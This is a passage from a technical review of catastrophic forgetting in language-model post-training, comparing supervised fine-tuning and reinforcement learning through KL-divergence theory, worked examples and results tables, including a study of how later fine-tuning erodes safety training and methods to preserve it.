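Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the skill. When they used ordinary SFT to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the news articles, its score on hard mathematics fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, but its score on a set of varied reasoning tasks fell only from 53.7% to 52.3%. Both drops occurred in the same model, with the same KL on the training data. Post-training, which had earlier turned the pretrained model into an assistant, had raised the mathematics score by 22 points and the reasoning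 score by only 4.

Across seven benchmarks, the points gained in post-training correlated with the points later lost at 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the post-trained model's measured score, so an error in that score moves both in the same direction. Still, they suggest that recently acquired skills are the most easily lost, which a single KL value on the new task cannot show.

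### Dependence on the starting model

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) studied how later fine-tuning erodes safety training. They trained Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, varying the learning rate and training length. As the KL per token from the safety-trained model grew, safety and helpfulness scores both fell. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models.

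At 0.3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 60 nats, which is far too large for general bounds such as Pinsker's to limit the change in behavior. The threshold is therefore an observation about these models and training methods, and other models may have a different one. Larger models kept more of their scores. Shenfeld and colleagues found instead that larger models faced the same trade-off, but the two studies measured different skills.

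Sabbaghi and colleagues then changed the safety training so that its results would last. They started from the lowest average reward a policy can have within a given KL of the safety-trained model. If the KL is ρ, with ρ small, and the reward has variance v, the average reward can fall by at most about √(2ρv). The worst policy is an exponential tilt toward *low* reward, so this is the square-root formula for reward gains with the sign reversed. When a model's responses all receive similar rewards, v is small and the average reward can fall less. Their method therefore puts extra weight on low-scoring responses during training, which makes rewards high and consistent.

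They compared the resulting models with ordinary GRPO models during fine-tuning on general instructions. The GRPO models scored higher on safety while the KL was small, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than the other models' at the same KL. Two models can therefore move equally far from their starting points but forget different amounts.

The same method helped preserve mathematical skill. Two models each scored 73.0% on a mathematics test before further training on programming. Afterward, the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 42.3%, while the one trained with the new method scored 64.5%. Both reached about 62% on a programming test.

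### Changes inside the network

A language model's outputs can change while most of the computation behind them stays the same. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for such cases by examining attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. They swapped the activity of heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct between slightly different versions of chemistry questions and found 297 heads for which the swap changed the answer.

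After SFT on science questions, about 52% of these heads were still in the corresponding set, compared with about 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its old skills, although its output distribution had a larger KL from the base model. The researchers concluded that output KL may not reliably predict forgetting, and that how well circuits are preserved may explain it better.

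The design limits both conclusions. Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the experiment compared SFT alone with SFT followed by more training. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the benchmarks for old skills, but Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about KL on the new task. The heads were identified using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so their survival is weak evidence about the circuits behind other skills. The experiment also tested only one model.

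Shenfeld and colleagues had also compared models with similar accuracy on the new task, checking whether each network still represented the same Wikipedia paragraphs as similar to each other. On a scale where 1 means no change, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. Here the model that changed more internally also forgot more, although changes in activations had been a poor predictor of forgetting in the toy network.

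### Why divergence on new prompts is not enough

A KL divergence measured on the old prompts limits forgetting, because by Pinsker's inequality, accuracy on those prompts can fall by at most √(KL/2). *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound for the average reward, and points out that a penalty computed on new prompts can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

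In general, a divergence measured on new prompts does not bound forgetting. A model that stored its answer to each prompt separately could change all its answers to the new prompts and forget nothing. A neural network forgets because different prompts share parameters, so how much it forgets depends on how much they share.

A simple model illustrates this. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers and a vector of features φ, and the log odds between the answers are w·φ, with the same parameters w for every prompt. Training on a new prompt moves w in the direction of φ_new. If this raises the log odds on the new prompt by δ, the log odds on an old prompt change by κδ, where

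κ = (φ_old · φ_new) / (φ_new · φ_new)

Suppose training raises the success rate on the new prompt from 50% to 73%, so that δ = 1 and the reverse KL is 0.111 nats. Suppose also that the model was right 90% of the time on the old prompt, and that the change favors the wrong answer there. Its accuracy on the old prompt stays at 90% if κ is 0, falls to 87% if κ is 0.3, and falls to 79% if κ is 0.9.

With κ fixed, the divergence on the new prompt predicts the loss exactly. ParityMNIST resembles this case, because every run started from the same kind of network and used the same two tasks. Chen and colleagues' data combine three tasks and two models, which probably differ in how much the old and new prompts share. This could explain why the correlation was so much higher in the toy experiment. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) uses the same overlap ratio in a theorem on forgetting under SFT,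 but the theorem applies to a simplified model, not to language models in general.

The correlation therefore supports using KL to compare training runs that share a base model and a task, but it doesn't establish that a KL penalty will prevent forgetting. The best predictor was the forward KL, while the usual penalty is the reverse KL, except in GRPO programs that put the K3 estimator in the loss. But Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

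## Does the direction of the divergence explain why supervised fine-tuning forgets more?

The direction explains little by itself. In the simplest theoretical model, a policy keeps its old behavior if the target distribution contains that behavior, whichever direction of KL training minimizes. Experiments also provide evidence against direction as the main cause, but their results differ on how much on-policy data and the learning rate contribute.

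### The argument from direction

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is an M-projection of the data, so it minimizes a forward KL, while KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL from the exponential tilt. Researchers call the forward KL mode-covering (a mode is a peak of the distribution) because it heavily penalizes a policy for missing outputs that are common in the target. They call the reverse KL mode-seeking because it penalizes such omissions only lightly.

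Chen and colleagues point out that these labels suggest the wrong prediction. A mode-covering method should keep more old behavior than a mode-seeking one, yet SFT, which is mode-covering, forgets more. They looked for an explanation in simulations with bell curves, where an old mode with 75% of the probability represented existing knowledge and a new mode with 25% represented the task to be learned.

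When the policy was a single bell curve that started on the old mode, it forgot slightly less under the forward KL, as is usually predicted. By the time its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.64 under the forward KL and by 0.70 under the reverse KL. When the policy had two bell curves, it forgot less under the reverse KL, which moved the second curve onto the new mode and left the first almost unchanged. Under the forward KL, its overlap with the old mode fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case closer to real language models.

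The two simulations seem to differ in their targets as well as in the number of curves, although Chen and colleagues describe both as fitting the new mode. Under the reverse KL, a single curve leaves the old mode only if the target is the new mode alone, since a target containing both would hold it in place. But a target with only the new mode would have pulled both curves of the second policy toward it. The first curve stayed at the old mode, so the target in the second simulation presumably included that mode, while the forward KL still used data from the new mode only.

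### Two modes and their weights

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out the mathematics of this two-mode model. Suppose the old and new behaviors have no outputs in common, and the policy gives the old behavior a total probability of w. If the training data contain only new behavior, the forward KL is

KL(p_new‖π) = log [1/(1 − w)] + KL(p_new‖π_new)

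where π_new is the policy's distribution over new outputs. The first term is 1.386 nats at w = 0.75, 0.105 at w = 0.1 and zero at w = 0. The second term doesn't depend on w. The optimum is therefore w = 0, even if the policy's version of the old behavior is perfect, because the data give it no reason to keep any probability there.

Training approaches this optimum slowly. If plain gradient descent adjusts the log odds of the old behavior, w falls at the rate w²(1 − w). Starting from 75%, w reaches 50% after 1.8 units of time, 10% after 12 and 1% after 104. So how much a run forgets depends on its length and step size as well as on the optimum.

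For the reverse KL, they chose a target that gives the old behavior a share α:

KL(π‖target) = w log(w/α) + (1 − w) log[(1 − w)/(1 − α)] + w KL(π_old‖p_old) + (1 − w) KL(π_new‖p_new)

Once the policy reproduces both behaviors correctly, the last two terms are zero and the optimum is w = α, so the policy keeps as much old behavior as the target contains.

Real behaviors overlap, so Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also studied two bell curves of the same shape whose centers are δ standard deviations apart. If the policy's old curve is already correct, the reverse KL can shift it only through outputs that could plausibly have come from either curve. The bound on this effect shrinks exponentially as the curves move apart, because it contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.61 at δ = 2, 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.011 at δ = 6.

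The bound also requires the policy's new curve to be far from its old one, which may not be true early in training. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new curve started further from the new mode.

### Direction or target?

SFT on new data and a reverse-KL fit to a mixture differ in both the direction of the divergence and the target. To separate the two effects, the table gives the optimal w for all four combinations.

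| Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New behavior only | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture with a share α of old behavior | α | α |

Both directions of the divergence have the same optimum whenever the policy can match the target, so in this model what survives depends entirely on the target. The direction matters when the policy cannot match the target, as with the single bell curve, and it also affects the path training takes.

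The explanation for reinforcement learning therefore depends on the target containing the old behavior. The exponential tilt doesn't guarantee this, because it preserves the old behavior's share only if that behavior earns at least as much reward as the new behavior. If all old outputs earn r_old and all new ones r_new, the tilt multiplies the base model's odds of old behavior by exp((r_old − r_new)/β). Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan derive an equivalent formula for OAPL, an algorithm that trains toward the tilt of a frozen earlier policy. If the base model gives the old behavior a share of 75% and both behaviors earn the same reward, the share stays at 75%. If new outputs earn 1 and old ones 0, it falls to 29% at β = 0.5 and to about 6 in a billion at β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used to train language models.

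The two-mode model also has no prompts. In practice, a fine-tuned model forgets mainly on prompts from other tasks, and neither the SFT data nor the tilt on the new task specifies how it should respond to those prompts.

### Which difference between SFT and reinforcement learning matters?

Chen and colleagues' main experiments used the same three tasks as their KL comparison but added larger models, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 billion. They measured forgetting on other tasks, including competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table shows the points each larger model gained on the new task, followed by the points it lost elsewhere. REINFORCE is a simpler policy gradient method that doesn't compare responses with one another.

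| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

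Learning more does not fully explain SFT's losses. On Countdown, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing elsewhere. After SFT on Countdown, Llama 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers, fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after GRPO it was 42.0%.

GRPO differs from SFT in having a KL penalty, weighting responses by their relative reward, and using on-policy data. Removing the penalty usually made little difference, which suggests that it isn't the main protection against forgetting. This result also weakens the explanation based on the reverse KL, because without a penalty the objective's target is no longer a tilt. REINFORCE usually forgot as little as GRPO, although it often learned less, so the relative weighting doesn't seem essential either.

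Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less than SFT, which they tested by changing the SFT data. In one version, the model generated new responses at the start of each epoch and trained on the correct ones. Two Qwen models trained this way on instruction and knowledge tasks matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses collected during a GRPO run also forgot only slightly more than GRPO itself. Both versions use maximum likelihood and so minimize a forward KL at each stage, which suggests that the source of the responses matters more than the direction of the divergence.

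Forgetting in self-SFT, which samples responses from the initial model only once, is harder to explain. Its correct responses come from the filtered model, which worked well as an SFT target in ParityMNIST, yet self-SFT often caused heavy forgetting in language models. This is possibly because the dataset had at most five responses per prompt, so the network could fit those responses instead of the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

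### A competing explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end of the sequence, accuracy had fallen from each task's best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. When the model reasoned before answering, SFT lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%.

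GRPO also learned some tasks less well than SFT. On questions about medical pathology images, it finished at 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT. SFT used ten times the learning rate of reinforcement learning, which may account for part of the difference in forgetting.

Lai and colleagues argue that GRPO forgets less than SFT because it learns mostly from problems within the model's reach. GRPO gets no reward signal from a prompt whose sampled responses all earn the same reward, whereas SFT always pushes the model toward the reference answer, even when that answer is far beyond the model's current ability.

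The REINFORCE results test only half of this idea. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE updates the model even when every sampled response is correct. It still forgot little, so skipping those prompts isn't necessary to limit forgetting. But REINFORCE, like GRPO, gets no reward gradient when every response is wrong, so the experiment can't rule out that skipping problems that are too hard reduces forgetting.

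Before training on a task, Lai and colleagues also tried removing the prompts on which the model never succeeded. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. This suggests that those prompts contributed more than noise, although the filtered runs also used much less data.

When they trained without a KL penalty, average accuracy on the seven tasks barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and they had to restart it from earlier checkpoints. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, the score with reasoning fell to 74.2%, compared with 86.6% for the base model and 88.5% for GRPO with the penalty. The penalty was unnecessary for maintaining accuracy on the trained tasks but may have protected some general abilities.

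### Replay

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that replay, which mixes examples of old behavior into later training, affects the two objectives differently. For SFT, it changes the target. If 10% of the data come from the old mode, the optimum moves from w = 0 to w = 0.1. The old examples must be in the training data, because mixing old behavior into the model's outputs without changing the data only sets a minimum for the old share, and training still removes the rest.

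For the reverse KL to a mixture, the target already contains the old mode, but a policy that rarely produces old behavior may not sample it. If w is 1% and each update uses 64 samples, 53% of updates include no old behavior. Replacing 10% of the sampling distribution with replay reduces this to 0.06%. To keep the same objective, the algorithm must weight each sample by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the mixed distribution. These weights never exceed 1.11, so they add little noise. Replay therefore makes the gradient estimates more reliable without moving the optimum.

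Replay reduces forgetting in SFT but may not bring it down to GRPO's level. On a sequence of three tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, Lai and colleagues found that replaying 25% old data reduced SFT's forgetting from 4.4 points to 2.8, while GRPO lost 0.4 points without replay.

### Separating direction, data and learning rate

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied these factors independently. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a stronger teacher's next-token probabilities. They trained on text generated by either the student or the teacher, and tried both directions of KL at two learning rates for each kind of text. In the main experiments, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning.

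Average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2–14.0 points at a rate five times higher. The direction of the KL and the source of the text mattered much less. In a finer comparison on Countdown, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training at nearly every learning rate.

The direction did affect learning. With the forward KL, average accuracy on the new tasks was 71–73% in every setting, but with the reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. A low learning rate with the forward KL therefore gave high accuracy with little forgetting. The learning rate still mattered when Piskorz and colleagues estimated the KL from sampled tokens instead of using the teacher's full distribution.

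Every run on a task had the same fixed teacher as its target, so the result is consistent with the two-mode model, in which direction doesn't matter once the target is fixed. It also challenges the claim that on-policy data is enough to protect old skills. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the comparison didn't include SFT on human-written answers or reinforcement learning.

The learning rate probably doesn't explain every difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues used the same rate for both methods on each model, although equal rates don't guarantee equally large changes to the model. *RL's Razor* ran each method at many learning rates, compared the best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting, and still found that GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT.

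### Self-distillation

If the target matters most, developers might reduce forgetting by choosing a better target for supervised data. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the model itself to produce the target. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and an expert's answer, while the student receives only the question. The student generates a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

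Shenfeld and colleagues start their derivation from the exponential tilt and assume that a model shown a good answer behaves approximately like the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The implied reward for a response is then the log of the ratio between its probability with the answer in view and its probability without it. They checked the assumption on a tool-use task. The base model solved 42% of the problems, and with the expert answers in its prompt it solved all of them. The prompted model's reverse KL from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. The prompted model is therefore a successful policy relatively close to the base model, although these results don't show that it is the closest.

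They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on three tasks. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average score on six older benchmarks.

| New task | Base model | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

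SDFT learned more and forgot much less. Its theory uses the reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that the forward KL worked best in practice, which is further evidence against the direction of the divergence as the explanation. However, their appendix says the main experiments used the reverse-KL gradient, so it's unclear which loss produced these scores. Training on text written by the same teacher gave worse results on the tool-use task, so on-policy data did seem to help learning.

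SDFT depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than SFT on the science questions. SDFT also needed about 2.5 times as much computation. The researchers had difficulty using it to teach step-by-step reasoning to a model that did not already reason explicitly.

*Denser ≠ Better* found much less retention with a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), whose teacher receives feedback or solutions. The researchers trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With a frozen teacher, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end, and tool-use accuracy finished at 9.9%. With a teacher that was updated more quickly to match the student, the model collapsed after the third task. GRPO finished above the base model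 in every category. SDPO and GRPO were both on-policy, so on-policy data did not guarantee retention. The researchers attribute the collapse partly to a feedback loop in which the teacher picks up the student's errors and formatting habits, then trains the student to repeat them.

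## Why can a KL penalty fail to protect old skills?

The usual KL penalty limits how much a model's behavior changes on the prompts it trains on, but old skills depend on its behavior on other prompts. The penalty affects that behavior only indirectly, through shared parameters. In experiments it has sometimes reduced forgetting, but not reliably, and models trained with it often learned less.

### Training prompts and old prompts

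The objective, including its KL penalty, averages only over the training prompts, so two policies that agree on those prompts have the same objective value, even if one of them outputs nonsense on every other prompt. The projection therefore doesn't determine how the fine-tuned policy behaves on other prompts.

The earlier two-answer model of forgetting shows what can go wrong. In that model, the log odds between the two answers are w·φ, where w is the shared parameters and φ is the prompt's features. Suppose a new prompt has features (1, 0) and an old one has (0.9, 0.4). A higher w·φ favors the right answer on the new prompt but the wrong answer on the old one. As before, the model starts with a success rate of 50% on the new prompt and 90% on the old one.

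Changing w by (1, 0) raises success on the new prompt to 73% but lowers it on the old prompt to 79%. Changing w by (1, −2.25) has the same effect on the new prompt and none on the old one, because 0.9 − 0.4 × 2.25 = 0. Both changes give a reverse KL of 0.111 nats on the new prompt, so the penalized objective has the same value. Gradient training makes the first change, because the gradient on the new prompt points along that prompt's features.

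With a reward of 1 for the right answer, this is the optimum at β = 1. If β is doubled, success on the old prompt falls only to 85%, but success on the new prompt reaches only 62%. A stronger penalty protects the old skill only by reducing how much the model learns, even though a different change could teach the new skill without harming the old one. Finding that change requires some information about the old prompt.

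### Forgetting on recent tasks

In July 2026, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* challenged the view that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. The researchers noted that Lai and colleagues had used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model might have seen similar material in pretraining. They built a benchmark called MRCL from five image-based reasoning tasks published between May and October 2025, covering medical images, shortest paths, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts.

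They trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the five tasks in that order. Each table cell gives accuracy averaged over the tasks, first as measured right after each task was learned and then at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that treats each response as a unit, and CPO is their own method.

| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 / 35.3 | 62.8 / 40.3 | 62.6 / 42.6 |
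| GRPO, no KL penalty | 55.9 / 44.3 | 59.3 / 48.5 | 66.1 / 56.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 48.8 / 42.3 | 58.7 / 52.2 | not tested |
| GSPO | 64.7 / 49.9 | 70.1 / 55.9 | 69.4 / 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 / 53.8 | 69.7 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 67.5 |

SFT lost 20 to 22 points, GSPO about 14, and GRPO without a penalty 10 to 12. Reinforcement learning again lost less than SFT, but its losses were still large. The comparison with SFT is not entirely fair, because the SFT models learned to answer directly while the others reasoned first.

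The researchers concluded that GRPO's penalty limited learning without preventing forgetting, but their results are more favorable to the penalty than that. It reduced forgetting to 6.5 points at both model sizes tested. Compared with training without the penalty, the 4B model learned almost as much and finished 3.7 points higher, while the 2B model learned 7.1 points less and finished 2 points lower.

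The shortest-path task shows both effects. The 2B model reached 25.9% on it with the penalty, compared with 54.8% without. The 4B model reached 53.9% with the penalty, then fell to 32.7% by the end. Without the penalty, the same model fell from 46.1% to 15.3%, which is below the 20.8% it scored before training.

### A bound on old-task losses

The same paper derives a bound from the KL on old prompts. Let K be the average KL per token from the old policy to the new one, KL(π_old‖π), measured on old-task prompts along responses written by the old policy. If rewards on the old task span a range B and responses have H tokens, the average reward on that task can change by at most

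B √(H·K/2)

The KL of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' KLs, which averages HK. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can then change by at most √(HK/2), so expected reward can change by at most B√(HK/2).

The bound shows which KL matters, but it is too loose to guarantee much. For B = 1, H = 500 and K = 0.001, it allows a loss of 0.5, so accuracy could fall by 50 points even though the next-token probabilities have barely changed. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points would require a K of 0.00001.

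Little of this looseness comes from Pinsker's inequality. Even the tightest possible bound allows accuracy to fall from 90% to about 43% at the same total KL of 0.5 nats. Any such bound must allow for the worst case, in which all of the change in the text turns right answers into wrong ones, though in practice much of that change may affect only wording.

### The Fisher approximation

Old prompts are often unavailable during later training, but we can still approximate the KL on them from the change in the parameters alone. Let u be the log of the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The KL from the old policy is the average of −u over tokens drawn from the old policy. The average of exp(u) over these tokens is exactly 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1. For small changes, exp(u) is about 1 + u + u²/2, so the average of −u is about half the average of u².

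If g is the gradient of the token's log probability and Δ the change in the parameters, then u is approximately g·Δ. This gives

K ≈ ½ E[(g·Δ)²] = ½ Δᵀ F Δ, where F = E[g gᵀ]

The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the old policy's outputs are to each direction of change in the parameters. In the two-feature example, the approximate KL on the old prompt is 0.036 nats for the harmful change (the exact value is 0.046) and zero for the harmless one. A penalty based on F would therefore favor the harmless change.

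A model with billions of parameters has far too many pairs of parameters to store F in full. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps only the diagonal entries F_k, one per parameter, and estimates them on data from the old task. Later training then adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ_old,k)²

Each parameter is in effect tied to its old value by a spring, which is stiffer if the parameter mattered more to the old task.

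Dropping the off-diagonal entries can make the penalty larger for a harmless change than for a harmful one. In the example, the diagonal version assigns 0.036 nats to the harmful change and 0.073 to the harmless one. The harmless change does no damage because the effects of two parameters cancel, and the diagonal entries contain no information about cancellation.

The approximation also becomes less accurate as training continues. If the log odds on the old prompt move by 3 instead of 0.9, the approximation gives 0.41 nats when the true KL is 0.77. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained Qwen3-VL models on single MRCL tasks and estimated that, within about 120 of the 600 updates, the parameters left the region where the approximation is reliable. Their results with EWC were erratic. After training on medical images, the 2B model lost almost nothing on ten other benchmarks and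 improved on several, although it learned less than with GSPO alone. The 4B model's score on questions about documents fell from 64.4% to 3.8%.

Continual policy optimization (CPO) avoids estimating F. A policy gradient update changes each parameter in proportion to its entry in g, so parameters with a large F_k tend to move further. After each task, CPO adds the parameters that moved most to a protected set (the top 2.5% in each weight matrix for the larger models) and penalizes later changes to them. Ranking parameters by movement gives the same order as ranking them by F_k only if other influences on movement, such as how strongly a parameter's gradient correlates with the reward, are similar across parameters.

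In the MRCL experiments, CPO reduced the average loss to about 2 points in the two larger models. In the 2B model the loss was still 11.5 points, compared with 14.8 for GSPO, the method CPO builds on. The Fisher argument explains only part of this success. It leads to a squared penalty, but using one on the protected parameters raised the 4B model's final accuracy only from 55.9% to 57.4%. CPO instead penalizes the absolute size of each change, which keeps most protected parameters almost fixed, and it reached 67.3%. The choice of parameters also mattered, since protecting a random set of the same size gave 56.2%.

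CPO did badly in some of Kumar and colleagues' tests. After training on medical images, the 8B model lost 64.7% of its score on the worst-affected benchmark. These tests used a single task instead of a sequence, so the researchers split each run into three parts and treated them as successive tasks. As a result, CPO protected nothing during the first part.

### Holding the model still on other text

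Another approach is to compare the model with an earlier copy on text from outside the new task. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used an early version of this, adding training on pretraining data to the reinforcement learning updates. Kumar and colleagues describe this as effective but say it requires complex data pipelines. They also point out that developers can't know in advance which skills a run will damage, so a small set of real examples may miss the skills that matter.

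Their alternative uses "content-free anchors", sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Before training, they record the original model's next-token predictions on 1,280 such sequences. During training, they penalize the model for departing from those predictions. The penalty compares the average embeddings of the predicted tokens (the vectors that represent them in the network), so replacing a word with a near-synonym adds little to the penalty.

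The random sequences are meaningless, but the model's predictions on them still depend on the parameters it uses for real text. Using them as anchors protects a skill only to the extent that the parameter changes that would damage the skill also change the predictions on the anchors. If a skill is at most κ times as sensitive as the anchors to every direction in which training moves, the drift on the skill is at most about κ times the drift on the anchors. Random anchors are sensitive to many directions, whereas real examples may miss those used by skills they don't cover. But when the new task directly conflicts with a closely related skill, protecting that skill in theory requires real examples.

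The table gives the largest relative loss on any of ten benchmarks after training on one task. The real anchors come from public datasets covering five kinds of skill.

| Model and training task | KL penalty on training prompts | Real anchors | Random anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, shortest paths | 33.2% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| 2B, medical images | 36.0% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| 2B, puzzles | 28.4% | 20.2% | 9.1% |
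| 8B, shortest paths | 14.2% | 12.1% | 3.1% |
| 8B, medical images | 7.6% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 8B, puzzles | 9.6% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

Average scores would have hidden much of the damage. When the 2B model learned to find shortest paths with GRPO and no KL penalty, its average score across the ten benchmarks rose by 0.4%, but its score on counting objects fell by 40.5%.

The ordinary KL penalty was the best of the older methods at 8B. In the 4B model trained on puzzles, its worst loss was 7.8%, better than the 11.5% with real anchors and close to the 5.5% with random ones. In the 2B model trained on medical images, counting fell from 82.5% to 74.8% with the penalty, compared with 26.9% under GRPO without it. But the penalty failed to protect the same model's score on documents, which fell from 68.6% to 43.9%. A developer who tested only counting would have missed this loss.

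Random anchors differ from the ordinary penalty in both the text used and the way change is measured. One experiment helps separate the two effects. The 2B model trained on shortest paths had a worst loss of 27.9% under GSPO without anchors and 14.5% with a plain KL on random anchors, so moving the comparison to other text roughly halved the loss. The embedding-based measure, with its weighting of tokens, reduced it further to 3.5%.

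On six further benchmarks, the same model's performance fell by at most 7.4% with random anchors and 29.9% with real ones. The real anchors included examples of reading text in images and preserved that skill, but they didn't cover understanding diagrams and failed to preserve it. In four text-only models, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting to begin with, so the large losses above may be more typical of models that process images.

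### Rewarding responses that stay close

Forgetting can sometimes be reduced without information about old prompts. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, using a measurement made entirely on new-task prompts. They taught Qwen2-VL-2B to recognize 200 kinds of object from the ImageNet-R dataset, in ten tasks of 20 kinds each. After the last task, accuracy on earlier tasks was on average 39.8 points below its best with SFT and 20.0 points below with GRPO.

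Equally correct responses could differ greatly in how far they departed from the model as it was at the end of the previous task. Rewarding only the correct responses with below-average departure reduced forgetting, while rewarding only those with above-average departure increased it.

Their method, RaPO, turns this into a graded "retention reward". For each response, it averages log [π(token)/π_previous(token)] over the tokens, replaces a negative average with zero, and calls the result d. It adds 0.5 × exp(−20d) to the response's reward. If two correct responses have d = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first gets 0.23 more.

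| Method | Forgetting (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 22.9 | 73.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 20.0 | 74.7% |
| GRPO, KL penalty and retention reward | 8.4 | 82.6% |
| Full RaPO | 4.7 | 85.9% |

The full method also smooths the scaling of rewards from one task to the next. Training on all the classes at once reached 91.5%.

Lou and colleagues explain that a KL penalty in the loss doesn't affect how GRPO ranks equally correct responses, whereas the retention reward does. But the original KL penalty of Ziegler and colleagues also ranks such responses by how far they depart from the reference, because it subtracts the log-ratio from each response's reward. The experiments didn't include that version, so part of RaPO's advantage may come from putting the penalty in the reward rather than the loss. The choice of reference also mattered. When the retention reward measured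 departure from the original pretrained model instead of the previous task's model, forgetting was 9.4 points.

The prompts in these experiments were unusually similar. Every task used the same instructions, and each prompt listed all the classes introduced so far. The KL on new prompts is most informative about old prompts when the two are similar, so RaPO's success here may not extend to tasks as different as geometry and medical images.

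### Forgetting within the training task

A model can also forget parts of the task it is still learning. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked the success rate on each test problem during GRPO training without a KL penalty. They defined "unrecovered loss" as the gap between a problem's best success rate so far and its current one, averaged over problems. Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 23.7% to 34.4% on competition mathematics. Its gains, measured at each problem's best success rate, averaged 28.2 percentage points, but its unrecovered loss at the end of training was 17.5 points.

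The model also got worse at some of the mathematics problems it was trained on. An exact tilt toward correct answers would never lower the success rate on a training problem, so this forgetting means that training did not reach the projection. The researchers trace it to the policy's effect on its own training data. As the model changes, it samples different responses, and different problems give GRPO a learning signal.

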